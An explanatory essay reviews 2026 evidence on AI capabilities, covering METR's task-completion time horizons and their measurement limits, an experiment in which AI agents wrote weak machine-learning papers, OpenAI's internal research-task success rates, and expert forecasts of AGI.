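METR, a research nonprofit, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools that can work through many steps) try each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

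The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent spends on it. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. A task's length also has to come from steps that depend on one another, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task.

METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling about every four months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the test's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. A flat line above 16 hours would therefore more likely reflect a limit of the test than a limit of the models.

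METR also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing down, and it declines to fit a curve with a ceiling. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off, and DeepMind's estimate of a floor has the same problem.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of short posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The horizon at 50% is 5.5 times as long as the one at 80%, but it would be only 3.1 times as long if every step of every task carried the same risk of failure.

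METR's results help to explain the difference. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even among tasks of similar length, its success depended on the particular task and not just on random error.

Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a rough estimate of half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

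Errors in the human times also distort the figures. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting them could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections are very uncertain, and the reduction in the 50% horizons could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The kind of task can matter even more than the reliability. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons in maths were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes. Poor perception explains part of this, so a short horizon doesn't always show a failure of reasoning. But anyone who cites a 16-hour horizon as proof of human-level reasoning has to say which kind of task it applies to.

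### Research that agents could not do

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from work in which nobody can check success automatically. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing time for experiments and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and one of the original authors then reviewed it.

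The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came out, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research itself was poor. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

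Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the experiments. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. This suggests that these systems could recognise a bad paper more easily than they could improve one. However, neither paper was good, so the reviewers might have rejected any paper they were given.

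This is a better test of open-ended reasoning than FrontierMath, but it is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and there was no human control group to show what a good researcher new to the topic could do in six days. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. Neither test shows how results change with scale.

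Newer models have similar trouble. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

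Hong (2026) got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities, so a high score on that index doesn't guarantee good work.

Given these failures, the system claim could still hold for research judgement, even though it has failed for many well-defined problems. The failures would be stronger evidence for it if they persisted in later models with better training for this kind of work.

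### Progress on real work

OpenAI's internal data suggest that systems are getting better at real work, though from a lower starting point than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. They still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run trained models.

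Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show how misleading METR's graph can be. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the graph predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score.

METR's own findings support that explanation. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR also warns that its horizons are closer to what a new employee could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts for ordinary jobs, but it isn't evidence that progress has stopped, because success on OpenAI's real tasks was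 still rising.

### Whether the cost is falling

The cost claim assumes that better methods won't offset diminishing returns. Evidence from Anthropic suggests they may, at least for now. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded its models were, by October, improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

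METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was much less sure of that number. If the finding is right, a forecast based only on compute and the old rate of improvement in methods would have underestimated progress.

But the public can't check most of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the report, saying the data could help competitors. Infobae says that the index used to measure progress covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

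Running the systems is also expensive. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. When its researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. They clearly value the help, but we can't work out the cost of replacing a researcher from this answer, because people still direct the work.

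### What sceptics and forecasters now expect

The leading sceptics have not changed their conclusions. In September 2026, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that LeCun still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Marcus's position is easier to reconcile with the record, since a system can excel at mathematics and still lack the breadth and judgement that AGI requires. LeCun's prediction covers every future language model, so the failures of 2026 can't confirm it. Before anyone could test it, he would have to say which kinds of reasoning he expects language models never to achieve, and whether a model with RL and tools still counts as a language model.

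Forecasts of AGI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

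The definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could reason better than most people and still fall short, so the experts' 2050 date is not a forecast of ordinary human-level reasoning. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

At the other extreme, Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mother Jones reports that even the people most worried about such risks usually think they are a few years away rather than a few months.

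These forecasts don't test the scaling laws. A forecaster may choose a late date because of cost, regulation or a demanding definition, without believing in any limit on reasoning. The experts also gave their answers months before GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, so the survey can't show whether those results would have changed their minds.
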